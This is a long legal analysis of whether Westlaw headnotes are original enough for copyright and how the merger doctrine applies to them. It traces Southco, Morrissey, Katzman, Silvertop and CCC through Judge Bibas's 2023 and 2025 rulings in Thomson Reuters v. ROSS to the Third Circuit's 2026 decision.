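Southco makes latches, handles and "captive" screws, which stay attached to a panel when someone removes the panel. It gives each screw a nine-digit number, such as 47-10-202-10. The 47 identifies a class of captive screws, and other digits stand for features such as thread size, material and finish. Kanebridge sold cheaper equivalents and printed Southco's numbers beside its own in comparison charts. Southco sued for copyright infringement over 51 of the numbers.

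One panel of the Third Circuit held that the numbers were not original. A later panel revived the claim after Robert Bisbing, a retired Southco engineer, explained in an affidavit how he had devised the numbers for a new class of screws. The full court then ruled for Kanebridge in *Southco, Inc. v. Kanebridge Corporation* (2004), in which Judge Samuel Alito distinguished designing the numbering system from using it.

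Alito accepted that designing the system takes thought, since someone has to decide which features matter to customers, which digits will represent each feature, and what each value will mean. But once 1 means aluminium and 2 means steel, an employee who knows the screw can work out its number without making further choices. Creativity at this stage would defeat the purpose of the system. An employee who used 13 for aluminium because it is the metal's atomic number would only confuse customers. Southco could not rely on the thought behind the design, because it had claimed a copyright only in the numbers and had said that anyone could use the system.

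Following a rule is not creative in this sense because the result does not depend on who follows it. Any two Southco employees who number the same screw correctly will write the same nine digits. Southco compared its numbers to a photograph of Oscar Wilde that the Supreme Court had protected in 1884, because in both cases the creative work came before a mechanical process. Alito disagreed because the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen his costume and arranged the light, and those choices were visible in the picture. Portrait photographers may follow conventional principles of composition, Alito wrote, but those are "not at all like the fixed rules of the Southco system". The contrast helps Thomson Reuters because an instruction to be concise resembles a principle of composition more than a numerical code.

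Ten judges joined this part of Alito's opinion. Eight of the thirteen, including Alito, also held that part numbers are like short phrases, which the Copyright Office does not register. Judge Edward Becker did not join the second ground, objecting that nobody had explained where a short phrase ends and a longer text begins. Few headnotes are as short as a slogan, but that line could matter for one of eight or ten words.

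Becker also thought that Alito should have considered the choices Southco made in designing the system. Becker found those choices unoriginal too, because customers' needs and industry standards had determined most of them and the rest were arbitrary. Judge Jane Roth, joined by Judge Michael Chertoff, dissented. She wrote that Southco could have used letters, more digits or a different order, and that *Feist* requires very little creativity. Under Alito's approach, the thought that went into West's guidelines cannot make a headnote original if an editor merely applies them, so West has to identify something that the editor contributed.

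Samuelson suggests another reason for the result in Southco. The company made its money from screws, and a copyright in the part numbers would have made it harder for customers to learn about cheaper screws. West sells the headnotes themselves as part of Westlaw, so the concern about limiting competition in a separate market applies less directly to them.

### Which of an editor's choices are free

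The freedom to choose points, which Laurie Oliver described in her declaration, is considerable in a long opinion but perhaps small in a short one. Davies told the judges that one five-page opinion, *Seymour*, had ten headnotes. An editor who notes nearly every point of law has selected little, just as West, in Jacobs's view, made no real selection when it cited every permanent series of Supreme Court reports. The choice of points is also easier to see in the full set of headnotes than in a single one, which shows only that an editor thought its point worth including. That is weak support for a copyright in an individual headnote.

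The guidelines restrict the choice of facts more directly, since an editor may include only those essential to the holding or legal contention. But the editor still has to decide which facts are essential, and two careful editors might disagree about whether a note on abandoned property should mention that the property was a boat. No code determines the answer the way Southco's code determined the digit for aluminium. Some headnotes, however, state a rule without any facts, and those leave the editor no such choice.

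The guidelines constrain editors' wording most, but how tightly depends partly on how the judge wrote the opinion. An editor can do little except trim a rule stated in one clear sentence, but has to compose a summary when the judge has spread the rule over several pages.

The "straight copy" that Bove discussed at the hearing was a headnote from *Seymour*, which Davies called Thomson Reuters's best example. ROSS had set the headnote beside the opinion in a table to show how similar they were, but Bove pointed out that ROSS had needed two sets of ellipses to make them line up. West's editor had taken three sentences from a paragraph, left out citations and other material, and condensed the result. Bove thought this showed a judgment about what was "salient". Davies answered that there "may be discretion" but no creativity, because West aimed to copy the opinion as closely as possible. *Feist*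 supports his distinction between discretion and creativity, since Rural had made a selection without being creative. But Rural's selection was the obvious one for any telephone book, and it is harder to say that every editor would have cut the *Seymour* paragraph in the same places.

Six developers of legal research tools filed an amicus brief for ROSS as Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). Relying on Alito's reasoning that creativity would defeat Southco's system, they argued that a creative editor risks stating the law inaccurately, which would defeat the purpose of a headnote. They compared the editor to an artist who reproduces parts of a public-domain sculpture as faithfully as possible, choosing the parts that would stand out to anyone trained in art.

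The comparison with *Southco* is weak in one respect, because a screw had only one correct number, but an accurate headnote can usually be worded in more than one way. Different wording will not mislead a lawyer as long as it states the law correctly. The developers also described paraphrased headnotes as simple restatements of fact about an opinion. That explains why anyone may use the point of law, but under *Feist* an editor may still own the copyright in original words that express it.

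ROSS has a better argument from *Matthew Bender*, where West lost even though its editors had some choice. ROSS can concede that headnote editors also make choices, but maintain that those choices are routine. Any competent legal editor would drop a citation, cut an unnecessary adverb or replace "he" with "the defendant". On this view, West's guidelines show how few realistic options an editor has when a headnote must be brief and faithful to the opinion. The argument is strongest for headnotes that stay close to one sentence of the opinion, and weakens as the editor draws on more of the text.

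The low threshold in *Feist* favours Thomson Reuters, as do the headnotes that condense a good deal of text. At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies whether someone who summarised ten pages of her writing in one page would be copying. He said no, but added that headnotes were not summaries. That is hard to maintain for a headnote that reduces a long paragraph to a sentence or two, because the editor has to decide what the paragraph's main point is. Drummond's remark in *Callaghan* that careful lawyers write different headnotes suggests that such decisions are often neither mechanical nor inevitable.

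ROSS had to defend the claim that none of the disputed headnotes was original enough. Montgomery-Reeves put aside the direct quotations and asked why this was true of the headnotes that ROSS's own expert had identified as changed. She told Davies she had looked at a lot of them, and that in some the editor had changed "significant language".

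## When an idea and its wording merge: Morrissey, Katzman and Silvertop

Under the merger doctrine, an editor who has changed "significant language" may pass the originality test and still have no copyright to enforce. Courts have considered the doctrine for contest rules, jewellery, computer programs and commodity prices. The outcome has usually depended on what judges decided the work's "idea" was, and they seldom explain how they decided.

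### From Baker v. Selden to section 102(b)

Lawyers often trace merger to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Selden's book explained a system of accounts and included blank forms, with ruled lines and headings, for using it. Baker published a book with a similar plan but different columns and headings, and the owner of Selden's copyright sued. As Judge Dolores Sloviter recounts in the Third Circuit's *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in the book gave no exclusive right to make account books ruled for the system. If people cannot use a method without the diagrams that illustrate it, the diagrams are "necessary incidents to the art", and the public may use them too.

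Congress put much of this into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976, which denies copyright protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. The section does not mention merger, which judges developed case by case. After reading 150 decisions, the latest from the mid-2010s, Samuelson concluded in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* that *Baker* was only a forerunner of merger, because it mainly concerned the difference between a useful system and an explanation of it. She found an earlier forerunner in a dispute over arithmetic textbooks, where Justice Story remarked that geometrical figures necessarily resemble each other in all works. By her account, Franklin's lawyers in the Apple case brought the word "merge" into use.

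### Morrissey: why a few wordings are as bad as one

Morrissey owned the copyright in a set of rules for a sweepstakes in which people entered with their social security numbers. He testified that he mailed the rules to Procter & Gamble with an offer to sell them. The company later ran a sweepstakes for Tide detergent, and its first rule was almost the same as his. Under both rules, entrants printed their name, address and social security number on a boxtop or plain paper, anyone without a number could use a relative's, and entries with a wrong number were disqualified. Procter & Gamble's main changes were to add the brand name and an address to write to.

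In the First Circuit's *Frank Morrissey v. the Procter & Gamble Company* (1967), Chief Judge Bailey Aldrich rejected the trial judge's reason for ruling for the company, which was that the contest was so simple that its wording followed directly from its substance and contained nothing original. Procter & Gamble's own evidence showed more than one way to word the contest rule. Aldrich still ruled against Morrissey, because a topic this narrow allows only a limited number of wordings, and anyone who copyrighted "a mere handful of forms" could stop everyone else from using the contest itself.

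Suppose there are eight sensible ways to word the contest rule, and eight companies each register one. A ninth company could not then run the contest without copying one of those wordings, although nobody has a copyright in the contest itself. Denying protection only to the eighth wording would penalize its author for coming last, since that wording is no different in kind from the first. Aldrich therefore refused protection from the start, saying that courts cannot treat copyright as "a game of chess in which the public can be checkmated".

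Aldrich also considered the milder remedy of a thin copyright, but that would not have helped Procter & Gamble, whose rule was nearly identical to Morrissey's. He held that copyright did not cover the subject matter at all, and that the company could use Morrissey's wording even if the copying was deliberate.

Aldrich called the rule "straightforward and simple" but never said how many wordings he thought there were. The Nimmer treatise, a standard work on copyright, long described the decision as a questionable extension of merger, but Samuelson found that later courts widely followed it. Courts have generally declined to set a numerical threshold, although one federal judge thought that even nine possible forms were too few for an author to own one of them. Many courts also disregard alternatives that are inefficient, impractical or contrary to industry expectations. Samuelson cites *Southco*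 and *Matthew Bender* as examples, which shows how close merger comes to originality. If an author had few options, a court may conclude that choosing one took no creativity, or that the choice was creative but has merged with the idea.

### What the Third Circuit has taken the idea to be

Franklin designed its ACE 100 computer to run software written for the Apple II, and copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs to do so. An Apple programmer had embedded his name in one of them, and the name turned up on Franklin's master disk. Franklin argued that there were only a limited number of ways to arrange an operating system that would run existing Apple-compatible software. One of its engineers had spent 30 to 40 hours studying whether the company could write its own version of one program, and concluded that it could not because outside software connected to the program at too many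 fixed points.

Sloviter defined the idea of each program by the task it performed. Her example was how to translate source code, the instructions a programmer writes, into object code, the ones and zeros a machine follows. Another programmer might well find a different way to do that. If the idea had been to run Apple II software, the alternatives could have been very few, but she dismissed compatibility as a "commercial and competitive objective" that had no bearing on merger. She did not decide how many alternatives there were. Franklin had conceded that it could probably rewrite some of the programs, and she left the rest to the trial court. Under her test, which the court has used since, idea and expression do not merge if other ways of expressing the idea "are not foreclosed as a practical matter".

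Three years later Sloviter applied this test to exam questions. Educational Testing Service, which writes the SAT college admission test, accused the Princeton Review, a coaching company owned by John Katzman, of giving its students practice questions copied from real tests. In one mathematics question the company had changed a 3 to a 4 and adjusted the five answer choices to match. In a vocabulary question on the word "reprobate", it had kept the same five choices and switched the order of two. The testing service said it had to retire at least 289 questions.

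In the Third Circuit's *Educational Testing Service v. John Katzman* (1986), Sloviter reasoned that the idea behind each question was the concept it tested. She was "quite frankly, unpersuaded" that so few questions could be written about square roots or dangling participles that none could be copyrighted. Nobody could own the rules of punctuation, and competitors had "ample latitude" to write their own questions about them. She did not estimate how many questions were possible and thought the point apparent from the questions themselves.

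That reasoning is convincing for square roots but less so for vocabulary. If the idea is to test whether a student knows the opposite of "reprobate", every version needs that word and an answer like "virtuous person", so a rival can change little except the wrong answers. Sloviter avoided the difficulty by treating vocabulary in general as the idea. The merger ruling remains good law, since the U.S. Copyright Office's *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Katzman* lists the decision as abrogated only on other grounds, by the Supreme Court in 2006.

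The court defined the idea more broadly still in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, also decided in 1986, which concerned a program for running a dental laboratory. Judge Becker treated the efficient management of such a laboratory as the program's idea. A programmer could organise a program for that purpose in many ways, so he counted this program's structure as expression. The Second Circuit criticised this approach in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) because a large program contains many smaller ones, each of which may have its own idea. A court that looks at the parts separately is more likely to find some that a programmer could hardly have written differently.

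The most recent of these cases before the ROSS appeal, the Third Circuit's *Silvertop Associates Inc v. Kangaroo Manufacturing Inc* (2019), concerned a banana costume. Silvertop, trading as Rasta Imposta, had registered a copyright in its costume, and Kangaroo conceded that its own was substantially similar. Kangaroo argued that copyright in the costume would amount to a monopoly on dressing as a banana. Judge Thomas Hardiman took the idea to be a costume that resembles a banana, and he found many ways to make one. Silvertop had supplied more than twenty examples that it accepted did not infringe, which differed from its own costume in curvature, length, material, tip colour and other features. Hardiman added that a banana costume could be any shade of yellow, or even green or brown.

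Rasta's examples were better evidence than Sloviter had in *Katzman*, where she relied on her own impression. But by conceding that those costumes did not infringe, Rasta narrowed what its copyright could cover. Above the Law's *Bananas Lead The Way To Costume Copyrights For Real Life Articles* (2019) wrongly complained that the opinion "ignores the merger doctrine". Hardiman discusses merger by name and explains why it does not apply. A better objection would have been that he defined the idea too broadly. If the idea were an ordinary ripe banana, he could not have counted the green and brown ones as alternatives, although a designer would still have had some choice about shape and material.

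Hardiman called merger a "rare occurrence". Samuelson disputes this, having found that the merger argument succeeded at least partly in more than half of the 150 cases she studied. But her sample consists of decisions that discussed merger seriously, so it cannot show how often merger arises in copyright cases generally. The Third Circuit did not find merger in any of its four cases.

### How broadly to define the idea

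The narrower an idea is, the fewer ways there are to express it. The law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts a murder mystery, which playwrights can write in thousands of ways, with e=mc², which has only one practical form. Most works fall between these extremes. A court can describe the same work at several levels of generality, and merger becomes more plausible as the description gets narrower. The Princeton Review's mathematics question, for example, was about algebra, about a particular kind of algebraic expression, and about the value of that expression when *x* is 4.

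No rule fixes the point where expression ends and the idea begins. In a 1930 case about a play, Judge Learned Hand observed that a copier can take material at different levels of abstraction, from the author's words up to the most general outline. Lawyers call this the abstractions test, but Judge Pierre Leval remarked in the Second Circuit's *CCC Information Services, Inc. v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports, Inc.* (1994) that it is "no test at all", only a way of seeing the problem.

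*Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991) illustrates the difficulty. The case concerned the chart of nine pitching statistics that Jacobs later contrasted with West's additions. The trial judge saw the chart's idea as predicting the result of a baseball game, and held that the choice of statistics had merged with it. On appeal, Judge Jon Newman described the idea as giving newspaper readers information for their own predictions. Many different sets of statistics could do that, so he found no merger. He and the trial judge reached opposite results on the same facts about the chart. Judge Sweet, who would side with West seven years later in *Matthew Bender*, dissented and agreed with the trial judge. Samuelson thinks Newman described the idea too abstractly.

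*Veeck* is at the opposite end. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided it in 2002. Peter Veeck had posted online a building code that a private standards body had written and two Texas towns had enacted. Although a building code can be written in many ways, the court took the idea to be the law of those two towns, which had only one expression, the enacted text, because a paraphrase would not be the law.

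The purpose of merger gives judges some guidance. In *Morrissey*, Aldrich worried that a few owners could prevent everyone else from running a contest. On that reasoning, a court should ask what later authors must remain free to do and define the idea accordingly. A rival examiner needs to test knowledge of square roots but doesn't similarly need to ask the same question. But courts disagree about which needs count. Sloviter gave no weight to Franklin's wish for compatibility. In a 2004 case, by contrast, the Sixth Circuit allowed a company to copy a Lexmark program exactly, because rival toner cartridges needed it to work in Lexmark's printers. Lexmark could have written the program in other ways, but the court considered what was practical for its competitors.

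### Ideas that explain and ideas that express opinion

In *CCC*, Leval considered how merger applies to works that consist almost entirely of ideas. Maclean Hunter published the Red Book, a guide to used-car values in different regions of the United States. Its editors predicted what an average car of each model would be worth over the next six weeks, rather than reporting past sales or applying a formula. One witness listed fifteen considerations they weighed. CCC copied large parts of the guide into a computer database and sold the figures, and many Red Book customers then cancelled their subscriptions.

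CCC argued that each figure was the editors' idea of what a car was worth, and that the idea and the figure had merged because the idea could only be stated as a sum of money. On this argument, anyone could copy any single figure, and therefore all of them.

Leval admitted that this argument was "not easily rebutted", but he thought that accepting it would leave almost no copyright in compilations, which Congress had expressly protected. Nearly any original selection consists of its author's ideas, as a guide to the best restaurants consists of ideas about which restaurants are good. He therefore treated the question as one of policy and looked for a reason to apply merger to some ideas but not others.

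Leval drew on *Kregos*, where Newman had imagined a doctor who claimed copyright in a list of symptoms that identify a disease. Other doctors would need the list to make a diagnosis, so merger should apply. Newman saw less danger in protecting a selection that reflects taste or personal opinion. As Samuelson recounts, Leval turned this into a distinction between two kinds of ideas. Some help people understand a phenomenon or solve a problem, and merger keeps them free for everyone. Others express only the author's taste or opinion, and Leval thought copyright could protect these because later thinkers need them less. He put the Red Book's prices in the second group.

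The distinction has some appeal, because a rival can always estimate a car's value itself. But section 102(b) excludes "any idea", with no exception for opinions. Samuelson also objects that courts would struggle to sort ideas into the two groups, and that they have often found merger for ideas that did not advance anyone's understanding, such as a jewelled pin in the shape of a bee. The Red Book itself was hard to classify, because some states averaged its figures with a competing guide's to set minimum insurance payments for wrecked cars. Its editors' opinions therefore affected people who did not share them.

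Thirteen years later, the same court retreated in *New York Mercantile Exchange, Inc. v. IntercontinentalExchange, Inc.* (2007). The New York Mercantile Exchange set a daily settlement price for every oil and gas contract traded on its floor. It used a formula for months with heavy trading, and a committee set the price for other months. The parties disputed how much judgment the committee's work took. A rival exchange copied the prices, and the New York exchange argued that they were expert opinions like those in the Red Book. The Second Circuit called the prices' originality "a close question," left it open, and ruled for the rival under the merger doctrine. According to Mondaq's *Commodity Settlement Prices Subject To Copyright Merger Doctrine*, the majority reasoned that a settlement price had to be a number and had to follow the market data, which left few ways to express it.

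The court distinguished the Red Book because its "average" cars did not exist, so the editors had no actual market price to discover. Subscribers were also told to use their own judgment, while the exchange's prices bound all its customers. In a footnote, the court called Leval's statement that the individual valuations were original "arguably dicta". What remains of Leval's distinction fits a restaurant guide much better than a statement of settled law, though a headnote editor's view of which point matters is closer to an opinion.

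### Merger as a bar to copyright or a defence

Courts and commentators also disagree about the effect of merger. The Nimmer treatise considers it a defence to infringement, which excuses a particular defendant's copying but leaves the copyright valid. Paul Goldstein's treatise takes the traditional view that merged expression has no copyright in the first place. Newman followed Nimmer in *Kregos*, and Sweet replied in dissent that most courts did the opposite. Samuelson concludes from her own survey that merger is sometimes a defence and sometimes a bar to copyright. As evidence that it can be a bar, she notes that the Copyright Office may refuse to register a work because of merger.

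The Third Circuit has described the effect of merger in different ways. Sloviter wrote in *Apple* that merger makes "the copyright unavailable". In *Katzman* she said that a limited number of alternatives "may be relevant to the extent of copying permitted", but does not by itself deprive an original work of protection. Hardiman returned to the first view in *Silvertop*, where he asked whether merger made the costume "ineligible for copyright protection". The court did not have to choose between these views, because it found no merger in any of the three cases.

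Whether merger bars a copyright or only narrows it matters most to a defendant who has copied closely. Under *Morrissey*, such a defendant wins because there is no copyright to infringe, but he may lose if merger only narrows the copyright. In 1970 the Second Circuit upheld a claim by the maker of the jewelled bee pin against a firm that had copied it exactly. A year later the Ninth Circuit allowed a competitor to sell a similar bee, since any two jewelled bees will look much alike. The two rulings are consistent only if the pin had a thin copyright.

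The two views can also lead a court to consider different alternatives. If merger decides whether a copyright exists, it seems natural to ask what choices the first author had when creating the work, whereas if merger is a defence, the court can ask what choices the copier had later. A competitor may have no practical option but to copy a program that its author could have written in many ways, as the Sixth Circuit found with Lexmark's program. Samuelson points out, however, that the Sixth Circuit held the program itself unprotected, so courts do not always separate the two questions.

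The label does not usually decide who must prove merger. Defendants normally have to prove their defences, but according to Samuelson, most courts put the burden on the copyright owner, who must show in any case that the defendant took protected expression. Evidence about other ways to express the idea therefore matters to both sides. In a case about the mannequins on which taxidermists mount fish, a New York trial judge found merger at the outset and dismissed the claim. The Second Circuit held that he had ruled too early and sent the case back so that the owner could try to show how many other ways there were to portray a fish. After a trial, the judge again found very few, even for the swish of the tail.

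## The trial judge's two rulings on the headnotes, 2023 and 2025

Judge Bibas applied this body of law to West's headnotes twice. In September 2023 he left their originality to a jury, and in February 2025 he decided it himself. He later acknowledged that he had considered the same precedents both times. Between the two rulings, he had changed his view of how an editor can create something original.

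### Why originality went to a jury in 2023

Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw's content as a compilation, and ROSS's early defence was that copying a few thousand headnotes out of hundreds of thousands could not infringe the copyright in the whole. The judge rejected this argument in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2023), relying on *Katzman*, the exam-question case, for the rule that a compilation copyright also covers any part that could have a copyright of its own. The cases ROSS cited involved collections whose contents the compiler did not own. In one, a publisher copied 61 percent of a rival's collection of state legal forms without infringing, because the forms were in the public domain and the publisher had not made the same selection.

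West's editors write the headnotes, so Bibas decided to compare each one individually with the opinion. He wrote that a headnote is not copyrightable if it "merely copies a judicial opinion", but is copyrightable if it varies more than trivially from the opinion. The parties disagreed about how much the headnotes varied. Thomson Reuters had evidence that they reflected its editors' own views of the important facts, issues and holdings. ROSS pointed to West's instruction to follow the court's language. A reasonable jury could have believed either side, so Bibas could not grant summary judgment.

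The judge set the trial for 26 August 2024. According to ROSS Intelligence, he postponed it on his own initiative four days before that date and invited both companies to submit new arguments for summary judgment. He later explained that he had studied the case materials more closely and realised that his first ruling "had not gone far enough".

### The change of mind in February 2025

Bibas opens his second opinion, dated 11 February 2025, by remarking that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and says he was mistaken to treat the overlap between a headnote and the opinion it summarizes as decisive. That correction allowed him to rule without a jury, because if an editor's choice of what to keep is enough to make a headnote original, it no longer matters how closely the headnote follows the opinion's wording.

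Bibas began with *Feist*, which calls the threshold for originality "extremely low". Timely registration creates a presumption that a copyright is valid, which ROSS could rebut by showing that the headnotes were not original. Bibas held that ROSS could not show this, because an editor can add creativity by "distilling, synthesizing, or explaining" part of an opinion. He then gave two grounds, one for the headnotes as a collection and one for each headnote individually.

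In a few lines, the judge found that West's selection and arrangement of headnotes easily met the *Feist* standard, though in 2023 he had said that the law of compilations did not fit headnotes well. This part of the new ruling drew little opposition, even from critics. William Patry, whose legal treatises Thomson Reuters publishes, wrote in *Westlaw and AI* (2025) that the originality of headnote compilations is unquestionable.

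But a compilation copyright would have been of limited use against ROSS. It covers only the selection and arrangement of the contents, so a defendant who takes some of the contents without copying either does not infringe it, as the case of the legal forms publisher had shown. ROSS's contractors had picked headnotes by topic from many opinions, and did not obviously reproduce the set that an editor had chosen for any one case. In *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) accepted that a collection of headnotes may have a copyright but was unsure whether ROSS had copied its selection or arrangement. Thomson Reuters therefore needed a copyright in the individual headnotes.

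### The editor as sculptor

Bibas wrote that comparing the editor to a sculptor made it clear to him that individual headnotes are copyrightable. No one has a copyright in a block of marble, but a sculptor who chooses what to cut away has one in the sculpture. Similarly, an editor cuts away most of an opinion and leaves the words that matter. Bibas concluded that all headnotes are original, because even one that quotes the judge verbatim is "a carefully chosen fraction of the whole". Penn Libraries, the University of Pennsylvania's library service, summarised the ruling as protecting headnotes "merely because the editor selected some text over other text".

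Goldman objected that people who summarise court opinions lack a sculptor's wide freedom of expression. But a sculptor carving a portrait also has to stay faithful to the sitter, and the likeness can still be creative. Patry found a more serious flaw in the comparison, which is that the judge's words were already in the opinion when the editor started work, whereas Michelangelo's David was not in the marble before he carved it.

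Cutting can sometimes produce a new text. A poet might black out most of a newspaper page so that the remaining words form a poem. An editor who joins fragments of three paragraphs into one statement does something similar on a smaller scale. But an editor who copies a complete sentence keeps the judge's exact words and contributes only the view that the sentence states the important point.

Bibas described that contribution as "the editor's idea" about which point of law is important. Copyright protects only the expression of an idea, and in a verbatim headnote all the expression is the judge's. The law does treat selection as creative in a compilation, which is the best argument for his conclusion, but a compilation copyright covers the combination of items. The baseball writer in *Kregos* could claim his set of nine pitching statistics but could not stop a newspaper from printing one of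 them. A headnote quoting one sentence is a selection of a single item, and it is hard to protect that selection without protecting the sentence. Such a copyright would not make the editor an author, though its harm is limited because anyone could still quote the sentence from the opinion.

Bibas did not grant summary judgment on any verbatim headnote. The law firm Debevoise (2025) thought this showed that he appreciated the limits of his reasoning, but he had just said that these headnotes were original too. His opinion suggests a more practical explanation. If a headnote and a judicial opinion contain the same words, a judge cannot tell from the texts which one the drafter of a memo question copied. Since his finding of infringement covered no verbatim headnotes, it did not depend on his claim that they were original.

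### How Bibas compared the headnotes

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes but asked for summary judgment on only two batches, of 5,367 and 2,830. Bibas left the batch of 5,367 for trial. He had earlier ordered ROSS to list the headnotes that quoted opinions verbatim or nearly so, and ROSS had listed none from this batch. Thomson Reuters treated the omission as an admission that these headnotes were protectable. Bibas replied that ROSS had perhaps conceded that they differed from the opinions, but not that the memo questions were copied from them.

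The batch of 2,830 headnotes came from ratings by ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. As Bibas described it in 2023, she matched each of the more than 25,000 memo questions with the most similar Westlaw headnote, and each headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion. She then rated the similarity of both pairs on a scale of one to five. The batch consists of headnotes that she rated a close match to the question but did not rate a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion, excluding those too old to be in copyright.

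In 2023 these ratings were not enough for summary judgment. Bibas set aside 1,623 of the headnotes because Thomson Reuters had not identified them precisely when ordered to. For each of another 1,019, ROSS had evidence that the headnote was identical to the opinion or that the question was closer to the opinion than to the headnote, so he left them to the jury. ROSS did not contest the similarity of the remaining 188, but the jury still had to decide whether they were original. In 2025 he allowed the 1,623 back in because ROSS's expert had analysed them herself and ROSS had been able to respond.

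This time Bibas compared the memo question, the headnote and the opinion for each item in the batch, partly to see how the drafter had worked. LegalEase had access to Westlaw, and if a question looked more like the headnote than the opinion, the drafter had probably started from the headnote.

He also had to decide whether the question was substantially similar to the protected part of the headnote. The test depends on how an ordinary user would see the two texts, and Bibas considered himself an ordinary user because he was a lawyer and judge. ROSS wanted him to require the texts to be nearly identical, as the Ninth Circuit does for thin copyrights. He did not formally adopt that requirement, but he applied the idea behind it that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe.

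Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters only where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. In practice, the headnote had to follow the memo question very closely "but not the language of the case opinion". He found that 2,243 headnotes met this standard. He says in one place that he looked at 3,384 headnotes and in another that he compared 2,830. The difference is 554 headnotes for which the parties disputed whether there were valid registrations. The 2,243 are therefore either about two-thirds or about four-fifths of the headnotes he read.

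Bibas listed the headnotes he found infringed in a sealed appendix. Goldman worried that Bibas had accepted too little similarity as infringement, and pointed out that no one outside the case could check until the court released the list.

### The invented example from Feist

Bibas illustrates the comparison with a made-up example. His headnote shortens the Supreme Court's 37-word sentence defining "original" in *Feist* to 18 words. Fourteen of those words appear in the same order in the Court's sentence, and the other four are "originality", "for", "purposes" and "has". The memo question in the next column of Bibas's table adds "Does" at the start and changes "means" to "mean". Otherwise it repeats the headnote, with the same four new words and the same omissions.

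A drafter who had only the Supreme Court's sentence would be unlikely to make all the same changes, so the question almost certainly came from the headnote. The judges in *Callaghan* reasoned the same way when they noticed that the rival edition of the Illinois reports repeated Freeman's mistakes.

Like Freeman's mistakes, the edits in this headnote need not be creative to prove copying. Whether they are original is a separate issue. If only the new wording counts, West contributed four common words. If the cuts also count, West contributed a shorter version of the definition, and the question copies all of it. The sculptor comparison therefore matters for lightly edited headnotes, where the editor mostly deletes. It matters much less for a substantially rewritten headnote, which varies from the opinion more than trivially and so would have qualified for copyright under Bibas's 2023 rule.

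The example does not fit Bibas's own standard very well. He said he had ruled only on headnotes whose questions did not track the opinion, but here all three texts are close. The real headnotes may depart further from the opinions. In her report for ROSS, Frederiksen-Cross said the headnotes in the batch differed significantly from the judges' text.

### Merger, the other defences and the issues left for trial

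Bibas dismissed the merger argument in one sentence, writing that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". He cited *Katzman* for the doctrine but gave no alternative wording for any headnote, and two days later the Authors Alliance objected that he had misunderstood the rule. Bibas rejected the *scènes à faire* defence for a similar reason. That defence leaves the stock elements of a genre, such as the damsel in distress in a historical romance, free for everyone to use. He wrote that nothing about an opinion requires an editor to reduce it to West's headnotes.

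He also rejected fair use, although two of the four factors favoured ROSS. One was the nature of the copied work, where he described the headnotes as "far from the most creative works". This shows that he thought some of them contained little creativity, which is consistent with his ruling on originality because originality requires only a little.

In 2025 Bibas also found the Key Number System original under *Feist*, a question he had left to the jury in 2023. ROSS said that a computer program made most of the organising decisions and that the main topics matched ordinary law school courses. Bibas thought neither point mattered, because legal topics can be divided in many logical ways and Thomson Reuters had chosen one. Patry thought Bibas should have examined those choices in more detail, given *Southco*, the part-number case.

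Several issues remained for trial. If Thomson Reuters sued over the 2,243 headnotes as individual works, a jury would have to decide which of their copyrights were still in force and properly registered. Bibas had not ruled on infringement of the other headnotes. The parties still disputed whether and how ROSS had used the Key Number System, and what it had done with 500 opinions that LegalEase had sent it with West's annotations. Thomson Reuters's claim for interference with contract and its arguments that ROSS was indirectly liable for LegalEase's copying were also unresolved.

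### The appeal questions of April 2025

ROSS asked for permission to appeal about a month after the ruling. The trial was due to begin in the week of 12 May. In an order dated 3 April 2025, Bibas certified the questions of originality and fair use for appeal to the Third Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Allows Early Appeal of Westlaw AI Fair-Use Decision* (2025) reported the next day that he had also postponed the trial.

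Bibas gave his reasons on 23 May. He thought originality was suitable for an early appeal because the question of how much "creative spark" the law requires was a legal one and did not depend on disputed facts. If he was wrong, the companies would be paying for a long, unnecessary copyright trial. He accepted that ROSS had a reasonable chance of winning.

His defence of the February ruling differed from his original reasoning. He called individual headnotes "the closer call" and described a headnote as the editor's interpretation of an opinion, without repeating the comparison with a sculptor. The editor has to separate the holding from dicta and decide which holdings matter most, and lawyers often disagree about both.

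This account describes the editor's work better because it identifies decisions that two competent editors could make differently. The wording of a rewritten headnote can reflect those decisions. A verbatim headnote is still a problem because an interpretation is an idea, and the editor has expressed it only in the judge's words.

Bibas and ROSS Intelligence also drew opposite conclusions from *Matthew Bender*, in which the court looked for "non-obvious choices from among more than a few options". Bibas thought that choosing which sentences to highlight involved such choices. ROSS argued in its petition of 14 April that industry conventions and the need for accuracy left West's editors with none. It told the Third Circuit that both of Bibas's rulings were wrong, because headnotes "parrot judicial opinions as best they can" and no jury needed to consider their originality.

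Thomson Reuters opposed the petition. On 17 June 2025, Third Circuit Judges Phipps, Chung and Smith granted it without giving reasons in a one-page order, *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025).

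## The Third Circuit's ruling that headnotes are original

The Third Circuit reached the same result as Bibas's second ruling. In the introduction to the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that "undisputed evidence" showed a "creative spark" in Thomson Reuters's materials, so the court held that they were copyrightable. "Creative spark" comes from *Feist*, where O'Connor used it for the small amount of creativity that copyright requires.

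The court also rejected fair use, because ROSS had used the materials for a "highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case.

The court had to rule for Thomson Reuters on both originality and fair use to uphold the finding of infringement, because ROSS could not be liable for copying headnotes that had no copyright. Its ruling on originality is therefore a holding rather than dictum.

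### The arguments about originality

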